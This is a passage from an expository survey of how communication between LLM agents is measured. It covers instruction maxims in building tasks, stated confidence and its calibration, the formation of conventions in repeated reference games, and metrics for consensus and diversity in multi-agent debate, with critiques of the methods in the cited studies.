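precision = needed facts stated / all facts stated

The message with two of three needed facts and one visible fact scores 2/3 on both coverage and precision. Each further visible fact lowers precision and leaves coverage unchanged. The evaluator can leave landmarks out of the count. In the server example, the receiver needs the rack and the age but gets only the rack, so coverage is 1/2 and precision is 1/4. Low coverage in one message is not always a fault, because joint sufficiency depends on what all the senders say together.

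### What the building experiments found

VanderHoeven and colleagues prove that an instruction is fully actionable exactly when it follows all four maxims. This follows mostly from their definitions, which make each maxim part of one of the two conditions, so the experiments are a better test of the idea. The researchers predicted that breaking quality or relation would make moves fail, because the instruction has no valid target, while breaking quantity or manner would more often produce legal but wrong moves.

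The teams had 20 turns on each of 20 structures, some of them partly built at the start. The table shows how many percentage points of the structure each team added, with standard errors. All the agents in a team were copies of the same model.

| Condition | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| One builder that sees all three views | 62.4 ± 6.0 | 63.5 ± 5.8 |
| Directors and builder, all seeing every view | 10.1 ± 4.6 | 16.1 ± 3.4 |
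| Separate views, standard prompt | 5.8 ± 1.6 | 6.5 ± 1.3 |
| Separate views, prompt to reason about the directors' messages | 8.7 ± 1.6 | 8.3 ± 1.6 |
| Separate views, standard prompt, no move-exploration tool | 1.4 ± 1.3 | 3.6 ± 1.1 |
| Separate views, reasoning prompt, no tool | −0.1 ± 1.5 | 2.5 ± 1.3 |

Most of the drop came from adding directors, before any information was hidden. A builder working alone finished over 90% of the structure, but adding directors cut its progress by about three-quarters or more, even though every agent could see everything. Part of this gap is artificial, because the lone builder also received three legal moves per turn drawn from the real target. Separating the agents' views then cut the GPT-5.4-mini teams' gain from 16.1 to 6.5 points. For GPT-4.1-mini, the drop was 4.3 points, which is less than the standard error of its gain with shared views.

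The reasoning prompt asked the builder to infer what it could from each message, identify the most informative director, and consider whether anything was false, off-topic or unclear. With GPT-4.1-mini in every role, the prompt raised the gain from 5.8 to 8.7 points (p ≈ 0.05). When GPT-5.4-mini directed the same builder, the gain rose only from 7.9 to 8.4 (p ≈ 0.74). The researchers suggest GPT-5.4-mini's instructions are already clear enough for a builder that reads them literally.

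The evidence for the prompt is weak, since this was the only borderline result among eight prompt comparisons. In a smaller test with different wordings, one version of the reasoning prompt gained 4.8 points, while its counterpart, which told the builder to read literally, gained 9.3. Mühlenbernd found that asking models to consider a speaker's knowledge and motives brought the strength of their social judgements closer to people's for Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but not for GPT-4o-mini.

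The move-exploration tool helped more reliably, improving results by 2.9 to 8.8 points under every prompt for both models. It interprets each director's instruction and estimates how far the resulting move would advance the structure toward the target. That estimate may give the builder information that was not in the messages, so the improvement does not show that the builder understood them better.

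### Which breaches did the most harm

To compare the maxims, the researchers used a simpler sign of each breach instead of the recoverability ratio. They also added directors based on Qwen3.5-9B, some of them trained on examples of instructions that builders had acted on.

| Maxim | Sign of a breach | GPT-4.1-mini builder | GPT-5.4-mini builder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | A language model judges that the block, its size or its layer is wrong | Accuracy correlates 0.06 with correct moves | 0.07 |
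| Relation | The builder follows a director whose side is already complete | Successful moves fall from 73% to 48% | From 82% to 65% |
| Quantity | The message is long | Length correlates −0.07 with failed moves | −0.02 |
| Manner | A director gives two instructions in one turn | Successful removals go from 100% to 98% | Unchanged at 99% |

VanderHoeven and colleagues conclude that teams suffer most from breaches of quality, then relation, quantity and manner. They rank the breaches by statistical significance, which depends on the number of moves as well as the size of the effect. The link between quality and correct moves is highly significant but tiny, whereas irrelevant instructions reduced performance by 17 to 25 percentage points. The two measures are on different scales, but these figures don't show that false instructions did more harm than irrelevant ones.

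Errors by the judge may have hidden some of the effect of quality. GPT-4.1-mini judged that 90% of one trained director's messages gave the right layer, while GPT-5.4-mini judged that 49% did. Treating two instructions in one turn as a manner breach is also questionable, since two clear instructions need not be ambiguous, and two correct ones score better than one on the recoverability ratio.

The results fit the prediction about stronger receivers better. With GPT-5.4-mini as the builder, 9% of moves were in the lowest scoring band, which covers failures and requests for clarification, instead of 23%. The share in the highest band hardly differed, at 26% and 25%. The stronger builder found a legal move more often, but found a fully correct one about as often. An evaluator who counted only failed moves would therefore think the messages had improved.

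### Why length is a poor measure of quantity

The main text of *Flout at Your Own Risk* reports that longer messages hurt the weaker builder (p ≈ 0.007) but finds no significant link for the stronger one (p ≈ 0.43). It bases the finding about the weaker builder mainly on the untrained Qwen director, whose longer messages tended to cause more failures. In the appendix, however, that director's correlation between length and failure is 0.105, which is not significant. The p-value of 0.007 matches the correlation across all five directors, which is −0.074, meaning that longer messages failed slightly less often overall.

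Even this result is hard to interpret because the researchers scaled length separately for each director, from its shortest message to its longest. With the weaker builder, GPT-5.4-mini's messages ranged from 13 to 41 words and the untrained Qwen model's from 65 to 601. A 41-word message from GPT-5.4-mini and a 601-word message from Qwen therefore both count as maximally long.

Length would be a poor measure of quantity even without this problem, since it does not distinguish padding from necessary detail. The researchers also tried counting colour words, assuming that an instruction for one block should mention few colours, but "put the blue block on the red one" needs two. They acknowledge in the appendix that judgements of quality and relation reflect the harm done by a message that is too long or too short better than its length does.

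### How certain a message sounds

Fact checks treat each statement as either supported or unsupported, but evidence often supports a statement only partly. Suppose the sender names one of the eight servers and is right 80% of the time, with its errors spread evenly over the other seven. A receiver that gives the named server a probability of 80%, and splits the rest equally, has an expected log loss of

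−0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂(0.2/7) = 1.28 bits

If the message leads the receiver to believe 99%, the expected loss is

−0.8 log₂ 0.99 − 0.2 log₂(0.01/7) = 1.90 bits

The exaggeration adds 0.62 bits to the expected loss. Too much doubt also raises the loss, to 1.56 bits for a receiver that is only 50% confident. With no message, the expected loss is 3 bits, so all three messages are better than none.

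In this example the receiver restarts the named server whether it is 80% or 99% confident, so task success would not reveal the exaggeration. The exaggeration matters once the receiver can choose to verify. Suppose restarting the wrong server wastes 20 minutes, and a two-minute check would prevent that. At 80%, skipping the check wastes four minutes on average, so checking is worthwhile. At 99%, the expected waste appears to be 12 seconds, so the receiver skips the check and loses four minutes on average instead of two.

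To measure the sender's side, the evaluator groups messages by stated certainty and compares each group's stated certainty with its accuracy. The confidence figures agents state may be almost useless. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B stated a confidence of 85 or more out of 100 for almost every answer. These figures had a correlation of 0.03 with the probabilities the model gave its answers, so weighting votes by stated confidence gave essentially the same results as counting them equally. According to research reviewed in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), models also use hedging words often, but these words do not reliably track the models' underlying certainty.

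Expressing uncertainty in words adds another source of error, because the receiver may interpret the words differently from the sender. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites studies in which people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to assign probabilities to 11 such expressions. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do and agreed almost perfectly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They disagreed most about "possible", which they put at 51% on average, compared with 37% for people. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) likewise found that models agree on the order of such expressions but not on the probabilities.

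The average difference has a small effect. If a sender correctly means 37% and the receiver understands 51%, the extra log loss on a yes-or-no question is about 0.06 bits. Understanding 89% when the sender meant 17% would add 2 bits. Petridis and colleagues also had the same model convert numbers into words and back. Most models were consistent, but a few did no better than chance. Stating a number avoids this problem but doesn't make the number accurate.

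### How receivers use stated certainty

A receiver can also give a well-calibrated message too much weight or too little. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) provides a way to measure this. The researchers told a model how likely an adviser was to be correct, then compared the model's change in confidence with the change that probability theory requires. Suppose a receiver is 60% sure of one of two options, and an independent adviser that is right 80% of the time prefers the other. The receiver's odds on its original choice should fall from 1.5 to 1.5 × 0.2/0.8 = 0.375, a probability of 27%. If the adviser were right 99% of the time, the probability should fall to 1.5%.

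Receivers respond to information about reliability. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) showed three small open models an argument from another agent and varied the description of its source. They measured the odds that the receiver would adopt the other agent's answer instead of keeping its own. Describing the source's track record as strong instead of poor multiplied these odds by 1.8 for Qwen3.5-9B, 2.4 for Llama-3.1-8B and 6.7 for Gemma-4-E4B. Describing the source as a professor instead of an ordinary member of the public multiplied them by 1.1, 1.0 and 2.2 respectively. In all three models, a professor with a poor record had less influence than a source with no description.

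Giving more weight to track record than to status is sensible, but the receivers had only the description to rely on, so a sender that exaggerates its record could gain the same influence. Gong and colleagues detected no difference between labelling a message as coming from a teammate, labelling it as coming from a tool, and leaving it unlabelled. The two results are compatible because these labels give little information about reliability.

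Arguments can also persuade a receiver when the sender states no certainty. Batra and colleagues found that, for Qwen3.5-9B, the other agent's reasoning without its answer shifted the log odds by 1.31, while the answer alone shifted them by 0.59. An evaluator should therefore rerun the receiver with versions of the message that differ only in stated certainty. If the receiver makes the same decision about whether to check when the message says "60% sure" as when it says "99% sure", it is probably ignoring the figure.

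Sharing confidence scores can improve results if the scores are corrected first. Lin and Hooi (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, adjusted each model's stated confidence using its accuracy on separate questions. When GPT-4o-mini then debated Llama-3.1-70B on general-knowledge questions from MMLU, the pair's accuracy rose from 78.3% without confidence scores to 83.1% with them. Some of this gain may come from how they chose the final answer, since they took the more confident agent's answer when they had scores but settled disagreements at random when they didn't.

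Measuring each agent's accuracy avoids this problem. Llama answered 82.0% of the questions correctly alone, 76.7% after a debate without scores and 83.1% after a debate with them. On this test, the scores helped mainly by keeping the debate from making Llama less accurate.

In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to state calibrated confidence and to use the confidence of others. The training reward for confidence was a form of log loss, which penalizes confident wrong answers most. They compared these agents with agents trained only to choose the best answer from a debate. Both groups started from a varied set of answers. Across six benchmarks, confidence training raised accuracy by an average of 2.0 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.9 points for Llama-3.1-8B. The comparison does not separate the benefit of stating confidence better from the benefit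 of using it better. Zhu and colleagues also prove, for a simplified model of debate, that weighting answers by confidence moves the group toward the truth on average, provided that confident answers are more often right. That condition can't be taken for granted without training, since Qwen2.5-7B tended to state a confidence of at least 85 for almost everything.

### Doubt that disappears between agents

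Often the sender does not state its certainty because the message format has no place for it. A command such as "restart server 3" looks the same whether the sender was almost sure or nearly undecided. Later agents may then treat a shaky decision as reliable because it arrives in a clean, valid form, which *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls "confidence laundering". *LProp* (2026) describes the same problem in tasks with many steps. If three successive decisions are independent and each right 80% of the time, all three are right only 51% of the time, but an agent that receives them as plain statements has no sign of this.

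The simplest remedy is to attach a confidence score to each message, which *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) lists as an established method. Shi, Zhang and colleagues found that passing on a signal of uncertainty reduced the receiving agent's overconfidence for every model they tested. But they argue that a single score leaves out why the sender is unsure, which the receiver may need to know to decide what to do next.

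In the server example, suppose the sender is still right 80% of the time, but its only mistake is to confuse the two racks. A receiver that is told only "80%" and divides the remaining 20% evenly among the other seven servers has an expected loss of 1.28 bits. If the sender adds "otherwise the same position in rack B", the loss falls to 0.72 bits, and the receiver knows which other server to check.

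Shi, Zhang and colleagues propose passing on part of the sender's internal numerical state instead, because it may preserve doubts that the sender's text leaves out. They accept that this makes the exchange harder to interpret. An evaluator can check a message such as "80%, otherwise rack B" against the sender's evidence, but cannot read an internal state this way.

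## Testing whether partners need fewer words as they work together

A receiver that keeps working with the same sender learns how that sender refers to things, so later messages can be shorter and still carry the same information. If the same machine keeps failing, "the old server in rack A, east" might become "the east one". Measuring message length within a single dialogue can miss this change, which appears only when the same things come up again. The standard test for it is the repeated reference game.

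Two players see the same set of pictures, usually in different orders. The speaker knows which picture is the target and describes it, and the listener picks one. The players then learn whether the choice was right and move on to the next target. Once every picture has been the target, a new round begins with the same pictures.

### How people shorten their descriptions

The psychologists Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer reported in 1964 that people who referred repeatedly to the same figures used shorter and shorter phrases, but only if their listeners could reply. In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) had eight pairs of students do a version of this task with 12 tangrams, abstract figures made from seven simple shapes. In each of six rounds, the speaker had to get the listener to put the figures in a particular order. One speaker first described a figure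 as a person ice skating with two arms stuck out in front, and by the sixth round called it "the ice skater".

On average, speakers used 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth, and their turns per figure fell from 3.7 to about one. The error rate was only 2%. Much of the drop came from having less to negotiate, as listeners asked for more detail on 36% of the figures in the first round and 3% in the sixth.

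Pairs could also use fewer words because of elimination, since a listener with one figure left hardly needs a description. Speakers used 4.6 fewer words with each position they filled in the first round, but only 0.4 fewer by the sixth. Elimination narrows the choice by the same amount in every round, so it can't explain why pairs used fewer words from one round to the next. Many newer versions of the game avoid this problem by keeping every picture available for every choice.

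### What to record in each round

An evaluator should record the length of each description, whether the listener chose correctly, and how much the description overlaps with the previous one for the same picture. The overlap shows whether the pair is settling on a name. Hua and Artzi (2024), in *Talk Less, Interact Better*, measure the lack of overlap with a word novelty rate:

novelty rate = (words inserted + words substituted) / words in the previous description

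The novelty rate excludes most function words and does not rise when a speaker drops a word. One person in the data went from "dirty truck going to bridge" to "dirty truck", which has a novelty rate of zero. GPT-4, told to shorten its messages, went from "bridge construction" to "overpass work" for the same photograph. Both words are new, so the rate is 100%. The second description is as short as the first, but the listener has to work out what a new phrase means.

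A low rate does not by itself show that partners need fewer words, because a speaker that repeats a long description word for word also scores zero. The rate can even fall while descriptions get worse. If a speaker adds three new words to its description every round, those words make up a smaller share of the description as it grows, so the rate drops. Gemini did roughly this in this study. The evaluator should therefore report the number of new words and the description length alongside the rate.

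### Practice, habit or agreement

Descriptions may get shorter and reuse earlier words because the speaker has had practice, regardless of who is listening. *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation* (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992) tested this with the same 12 tangrams by giving speakers a new listener after six rounds. Speakers went from 40.7 words per figure to 8.2 with their first listener, then back up to 30.4 with a newcomer who had not heard the first game. Practice therefore accounts for about 10 of the 32 words saved, and the rest depended on who was listening.

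Players may also use the same words because anyone would use them for that picture. To check for this, the evaluator can compare real pairs with pairs assembled from different games. For each round of one game, the evaluator finds a round of another game in which a different pair described the same picture at about the same stage, then pairs one player from each game. Both players have had practice with the picture, but not with each other.

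Suppose one pair calls a figure "the dancer" and another calls it "the kite". Players in each real pair share a name, but a pair assembled from one player from each does not. If every pair says "the dancer", real and assembled pairs overlap equally, and the name comes from what the players already had in common before the game. The comparison is especially important for copies of one model, which are likely to choose the same words anyway.

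Assembled pairs keep the description lengths of the real games, so this control tests shared wording but not shortening. To show that a pair has formed its own convention, which psychologists call a conceptual pact, an evaluator needs evidence both that descriptions get shorter within real pairs and that real pairs share more wording than assembled ones.

### What models did without training

Hua and Artzi's 2024 study set the pattern for later work, though it is now mainly of historical interest. They tested GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Claude 3 Opus and two open models, IDEFICS and LLaVA. Each model described four similar photographs to a GPT-4 listener over six rounds.

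When the prompt gave only the rules of the game, GPT-4, Gemini and Claude wrote longer descriptions as the game went on, and the two open models mostly repeated themselves. An instruction based on Grice's maxim of quantity led GPT-4 and Claude to shorten their messages, but they kept introducing new words. A direct instruction to shorten messages also worked on Gemini, but all three models still introduced new words. They shortened their messages and kept their wording stable only when the prompt also told them to reuse words from earlier messages and to stop changing a message once it could get no shorter. Such a detailed prompt tests whether a model can follow instructions, but gives little evidence of whether it would adapt on its own.

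### Training models to form conventions

Two studies from 2025 directly trained models to use fewer words as they work with a partner. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (Hua, Wang and Artzi, 2025) took examples of human dialogue from 2,000 television scripts, using a program to find things that characters mentioned once and later mentioned again in fewer words. It then trained models to prefer the full phrase for the first mention and the shorter phrase for the later one. The preference for a full first mention matters because a model that has learned only to be brief may use shorthand before its partner can understand it. The models also learned to put a special marker before anything they were mentioning again.

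The test was a text-only game in which the speaker had to describe an everyday object, such as a dustpan, without naming it. GPT-4o-mini was the listener. Over six rounds, the trained Gemma model's messages shrank from 42.1 characters to 31.0 (26%), and the trained Llama model's from 48.4 to 41.6 (14%). Accuracy rose over the same rounds. Human messages ended at 17.3 characters, still much shorter than either model's.

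Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, trained a speaker model to use shorter descriptions without examples of people shortening their language. The speaker played simulated games with a listener model, using four images. At each turn the speaker produced four candidate descriptions, and the listener guessed which image each one described. The researchers then trained the speaker to prefer the shortest description that led to a correct guess over every candidate that was longer or that failed.

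This rule never compares a description with those from earlier rounds. Descriptions can still get shorter over a game, because a short description that would fail at first may succeed once the listener has seen a longer one for the same image.

When human listeners played with photographs, the trained speaker's messages became 41% shorter over the game and success rose 16%. With tangrams, messages became 29% shorter and success rose 27%. Other speakers, rewarded only for success, wrote messages that became 7% longer over a game, presumably because extra detail helps avoid errors and length wasn't penalized. Speakers rewarded only for short messages brought listeners close to chance on photographs, though the researchers tested these speakers only with model listeners.

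The speaker trained for success alone was more accurate than the one trained for both, so part of the 16% rise was the second speaker recovering accuracy it had lost by being brief at the start. People did respond faster to the second speaker's final descriptions than to those of the success-only speaker, although some of that difference is probably reading time. The effect was smaller in another model, a trained Pixtral speaker whose messages to a GPT-5-mini listener became only about 13% shorter.

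Vaduguru and colleagues did not compare real pairs with assembled ones. Their listeners could only click on an image, so the speaker chose every name and might have shortened its descriptions the same way for any listener. Replacing the listener halfway through a game would test this. If the speaker kept using its shorthand with the new listener, it would have learned to shorten its descriptions over time but not to track what its listener knows.

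Both studies also show that people vary more than the early experiments suggest. Vaduguru and colleagues classed 9 of 30 human speakers in the photograph games, and 6 of 12 in the tangram games, as inconsistent because they kept changing their wording. Hua and colleagues left out 35.5% of their human games for the same reason, judging that these participants had misunderstood the instructions. The human results they report are therefore a target for the models, and better than a typical participant achieved.

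### Shared wording without an agreement

In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (June 2026), Wang, Mishra and colleagues applied the assembled-pair control to language models. They took recordings of 42 pairs of people playing a tangram game and had 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents play an adapted version. Each board had 20 pieces. Players lost two points for a wrong guess, which also extended the round, and gained one point for a correct guess, after which they swapped roles. Because agents can't click, each piece had a two-letter tag that the guesser gave as its answer and the speaker was not allowed to reveal.

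| | People | GPT-5 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Successful rounds | 99.8% | 95.0% |
| Speaker's words, first time a piece is the target | 29.0 | 71.7 |
| Speaker's words, second time | 15.3 | 69.1 |
| Turns with shared wording, real pairs | About one in five | 97.9% |
| Turns with shared wording, assembled pairs | Very few | 98.2% |

People nearly halved the length of their descriptions the second time a piece came up, while the agents shortened theirs by less than 4%. Real human pairs shared far more wording than assembled ones, but there was no detectable difference between real and assembled agent pairs. An evaluator who looked only at the 97.9% figure would have concluded that the agents were adapting to each other very well.

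However, the overlap measure left real agent pairs almost no room to score higher than assembled ones. It counts a turn as shared if it contains any phrase the pair has in common, and the agents' turns were so long (about 59 tokens, compared with 7 for people) that nearly all of them qualified. The result shows that high overlap is poor evidence of an agreement, but it doesn't rule one out. A second measure, which tracked how much shared wording each round contained, showed a modest gap between real and assembled agent pairs in the middle of the game. The better evidence against agreements is that the descriptions hardly got shorter.

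The human comparison has a weakness too. Real human games lasted 78 rounds on average and assembled ones about 10, so real pairs had many more chances to repeat a phrase. The researchers also matched human rounds by the piece's outline, so matched pieces could differ in colour or size, but matched agent rounds by the exact piece. Both choices probably made the difference between real and assembled human pairs look larger than it was.

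Wang and colleagues also report that agents failed more often late in the game, and take this as a sign that the agents were not using their shared history. The stopping rule is a simpler explanation. A session ended as soon as a speaker revealed a tag, and all 45 agent sessions ended that way. Of the 905 agent rounds, 45 were unsuccessful, which suggests that every failure was a revealed tag and therefore came in the last round of its session.

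Because the sessions ended early, each piece was the target only 1.7 times on average for agents, compared with 3.9 for people. The study therefore provides little evidence about what agents would do after many repetitions. All the agents also saw boards from a single human game, and GPT-5 was the only model tested. The instructions gave neither people nor agents a reason to be brief, but people find long descriptions tiring. Vaduguru and colleagues' results suggest that models may need an explicit penalty for length before they shorten their descriptions.

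### What the games leave out

In open-ended work, partners don't refer to the same things at regular intervals. *CRAFT*'s builders, for example, need a different instruction every turn, so a longer message late in the task may only mean that the task got harder. People still form conventions in freer settings. *Characterizing Language Use in a Collaborative Situated Game* (2025) examines conversations between people playing the puzzle game Portal 2 and finds that players came to refer to portals by colour alone. An evaluator can measure this kind of shortening by finding repeated mentions of the same thing and comparing their lengths, instead of comparing whole messages.

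Hua and colleagues tested something similar on 481 replies from dialogues in which an assistant answers questions from a document. In 121 cases, the trained Gemma model's reference to something already mentioned was more concise than the original model's, and in 45 it was less concise. Most of the rest were ties. GPT-4o judged which reference was more concise, and the test did not measure whether a reader would still understand the more concise one. The result is some evidence that the training carries over to other tasks, but it doesn't show that partners become more efficient as they work together.

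Shortening is also sometimes the wrong response. If a listener picks the wrong picture, the speaker should usually say more about that picture the next time. A score that rewards steadily falling length would penalise the longer description, so the evaluator should look separately at descriptions that follow an error.

Agents gain little from forming conventions when their partners change often. In Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark's experiment, six rounds with one listener took a total of about 101 words per figure. If the speaker had met a new listener every round, and each had needed as many words as the first newcomer, the total would have been about 193. Evaluators should not expect agents that meet only once to shorten their descriptions.

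A newcomer to an established pair may not be able to learn its shorthand just by listening in. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark varied what the second listener had done during the first game. Speakers used 15.4 words per figure with someone who had sat beside them as a silent participant, 22.6 with someone who had watched the figures and heard everything over a video link, and 30.4 with a complete newcomer. They used the most, 45.5, with someone who had heard the conversation but could not see the figures. An agent that joins a team and receives only the transcript may be in the same position, since it can read the names but can't see what they refer to.

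Hua and Artzi's listener tests give a rough idea of how much harder shortened descriptions are for a newcomer to understand. GPT-4 had to pick photographs from descriptions that people had written for each other. Without the history of the game, its accuracy fell from 87.5% on first-round descriptions to 83.8% on last-round ones. With the history, it rose from 88.9% to 91.2%. The loss is small, probably because "dirty truck" still describes a photograph of a dirty truck. A newcomer would learn almost nothing from a name such as "the usual one".

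After the last round, an evaluator can replace the listener with one that has no history and tell the speaker about the change. The new listener's accuracy on the old, shortened descriptions shows how much they depend on shared history. If the speaker adapts to the new listener, its next descriptions should get longer.

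## Measuring group discussion when the agents reach consensus

Most of the measures so far assess how a message helps one receiver. When agents discuss a question until they agree, their consensus is weak evidence of good communication, because they can also reach it by copying, repeating or deferring to one another.

### Why a unanimous vote can be weak evidence

Suppose a machine is as likely to be faulty as not, and three agents each have a private sensor that is right 70% of the time. The first agent writes "my sensor shows a fault, so it's faulty". The second writes "I agree, it's faulty", and the third writes "agreed". The vote is three to nil, but how much it is worth depends on what the last two agents did:

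| What the second and third agents did | Probability that the machine is faulty |
|---|---|
| Each reported its own sensor | 93% |
| Both copied the first agent without checking their sensors | 70% |
| Both saw no fault on their sensors but gave way | 30% |

In the last case, the team's evidence is two to one against the answer that all three agents gave.

Copying raises agreement and lowers accuracy. Three agents that all report their own sensor readings are unanimous 37% of the time, and their majority is right 78% of the time. If the last two always copy the first, the team is unanimous every time but right only 70% of the time. An evaluator who ranked teams by consensus would choose the team that copies.

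The evaluator can tell these cases apart by recording each agent's answer before that agent reads the others' answers. *When Order Matters* (2026) uses such answers to measure influence in debates between strong and weak models. It counts only the questions (about 45%) on which the two sides first disagreed and the group finally chose one side's answer. Almost every debate (99.9%) ended with a majority, so reaching one revealed almost nothing about how the debate had gone.

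*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* found that agents often switched from right to wrong answers after reading their peers' reasoning, and that debate could lower accuracy even when strong models outnumbered weak ones. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna report that debate among copies of one model often did worse on hard benchmarks than a single model working alone.

### Different words are not different information

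One way to look for copying is to measure how much the agents' messages differ. Lee, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GEMMAS*, treat a discussion as a graph in which each agent is a point and each arrow carries one agent's output to another. Their Information Diversity Score is

IDS = Σ wᵢⱼ(1 − sᵢⱼ) / Σ wᵢⱼ

The sums run over pairs of agents. The similarity sᵢⱼ is the average of two numbers, one based on shared words and one on a language model's numerical representation of meaning. The weight wᵢⱼ is 0, 1 or 2, with one point if a direct link joins the two agents and another if one agent's output depends on the other's earlier output. If linked agents write nearly the same thing, the score is close to zero.

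Lee and colleagues tested teams of four agents on five sets of mathematics problems. One agent planned, one wrote code, one solved the problem formally and one deliberately proposed plausible but wrong solutions. After two rounds, a fifth agent gave the final answer. The table shows some of the results for Qwen2.5-7B, along with a second measure, the Unnecessary Path Ratio (UPR). In the baseline, every agent could message every other. G-Designer learns which agents to link, and AgentPrune is the link-removal method described earlier.

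| Problems | Team design | Accuracy | IDS | UPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Baseline | 85.6% | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| GSM8K | G-Designer | 87.4% | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| MultiArith | Baseline | 99.4% | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| MultiArith | AgentPrune | 99.4% | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| AQuA | Baseline | 59.6% | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| AQuA | G-Designer | 50.4% | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| SVAMP | Baseline | 88.9% | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| SVAMP | AgentPrune | 87.1% | 0.41 | 0.97 |

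Lee and colleagues emphasise that on GSM8K, two teams that differ by 2.1% in accuracy differ by 12.8% in diversity and 80% in unnecessary paths. These are relative differences, and the absolute gap in diversity is only 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. On AQuA, the more diverse team solved nine percentage points fewer problems. Diversity can rise because agents contribute different evidence, but also because one of them is wrong or off topic. In these teams, the agent that proposes wrong solutions may well raise the diversity score.

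A simpler measure, argument diversity, is even easier to mislead. Zargari Marandi (2026), in *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality*, calculates it from the words of three or more letters in each agent's response:

AD = average over pairs of (1 − shared words / all distinct words in the pair)

This formula gives "server faulty, rack A" and "machine broken, rack A" a score of 0.8 because they share one word out of five, although they mean the same thing. It ignores the letters A and B, so "fault in rack A" and "fault in rack B" score zero even though they contradict each other.

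Zargari Marandi had three models forecast how 20 world events would affect inflation, with five repetitions per event. Diversity was highest when the agents never saw each other's responses. The three debate formats scored 0.05 to 0.08 lower, with no detectable difference among them. Agents that take up each other's terms during a discussion will therefore tend to score lower on diversity than agents that have no discussion.

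CORE combines variety of topic with penalties for repetition. Pandey, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CORE*, define it as

CORE = [H(C) / log K] × (1 − r)^α × (1 − c)^β

H(C) is the entropy of the topics in the dialogue, after a program has grouped similar content, and K is the maximum number of topics. The variable r is the share of phrases that occur more than once, and c is the average similarity between one turn and the next. The exponents α and β come from the dialogues: α measures how heavily the text relies on its most common words, and β measures how quickly new words keep appearing. The same amount of repetition can therefore lower one system's score more than another's.

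Pandey and colleagues ran 5,760 ten-turn dialogues between pairs of small open models, using three opening instructions. The dialogues averaged 0.247 on CORE when the models chatted casually with no agenda, 0.163 when they worked together on a puzzle, and 0.155 when they competed in a negotiation. Like lexical density, CORE gives lower scores to agents that stay on one topic and reuse its terms, which a shared task often requires.

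CORE detects agents stuck in a loop, but lexical variety can rise without the agents adding anything true or relevant. Two negotiators that kept repeating the same pair of sentences scored 0.004. Another pair of agents scored 0.407 in a dialogue about a hidden message in a grid, where they found number sequences and decoded them. The instructions mentioned a puzzle but never supplied one, so the agents had invented the grid and everything they found in it.

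### Measures that can reward copying

Counting how often agents refer to each other seems a more direct test of whether they are listening. Zargari Marandi's peer-reference rate is the share of turns that name another agent and also contain "agree", "disagree", "challenge" or "support". The same study measures consensus formation as

CF = 1 − (variance of the final forecasts / variance of the first forecasts)

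and limits the result to between 0 and 1. If two agents write "I agree with Agent A" and adopt its forecast, consensus formation is 1 and two of the three turns count as peer references, even if neither agent has considered A's reasons.

The two measures were higher under different formats. Agents referred to peers more often when they could see messages from the current round. They converged most under a format in which a judge model ranked the agents and silenced the lowest-ranked one in the second round. Consensus formation was 0.29 higher there than in the same format without ranking and silencing. Some of that convergence may come from silencing an agent rather than persuading it. Neither measure depends on whether the forecasts were correct.

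The Unnecessary Path Ratio has the opposite problem, because it depends almost entirely on correctness. A path is a chain of linked agents, and the formula is

UPR = 1 − necessary paths / all paths

Lee and colleagues count a path as necessary if at least half the agents on it gave the correct answer. They do not remove the path to see what changes, or check whether its messages repeat each other. If two agents copy the first, every path counts as necessary when the first agent is right and unnecessary when it is wrong, although the messages are equally redundant in both cases. A path on which two agents err and a third corrects them also counts as unnecessary, since only one of the three agents was right.

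This makes the SVAMP result hard to interpret. Lee and colleagues take the ratio of 0.97 as a sign of redundant or repetitive communication, but the team still solved 87% of the problems. The ratio shows that most chains contained mostly wrong answers, which may have been repetitive or varied attempts that the final agent corrected. To find redundant links, an evaluator should block individual links and rerun the team, as the pruning studies did.

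### Following single facts through a discussion

Measures based on wording can't show whether a particular piece of evidence survived. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, built a framework called DELIBTRACE to track this:

1. GPT-5 splits the background to a question into short, separate facts and marks those whose omission could change the judgement.
2. Each agent gets some of the facts and an initial position, yes or no.
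3. The agents discuss the question for three rounds.
4. After each round, a language model lists the facts and the position in each agent's latest output.

If B is the set of facts the agents started with and B′ is the set found in their outputs after a round, then

retention = facts in both B and B′ / facts in either

The framework also measures the entropy of the agents' positions, which falls to zero when they all agree.

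Wan and colleagues used 710 moral dilemmas on which people had disagreed and 1,044 questions based on news articles. Before the discussion, the agents' outputs together contained practically all the critical facts. The table shows how much remained after three rounds in which every agent read every other:

| Model | Critical facts retained, moral dilemmas | Critical facts retained, news |
|---|---|---|
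| GPT-4.1 | 47% | 32% |
| Gemini 3 | 77% | 65% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 78% | 72% |

GPT-4.1 did even worse on news when the agents passed messages along a chain, retaining 27% of the critical facts. Its agents' positions grew more alike over the same rounds. On news questions, GPT-4.1 agents lost 68% of the critical facts over three rounds when they read each other's outputs, compared with 19% when they didn't.

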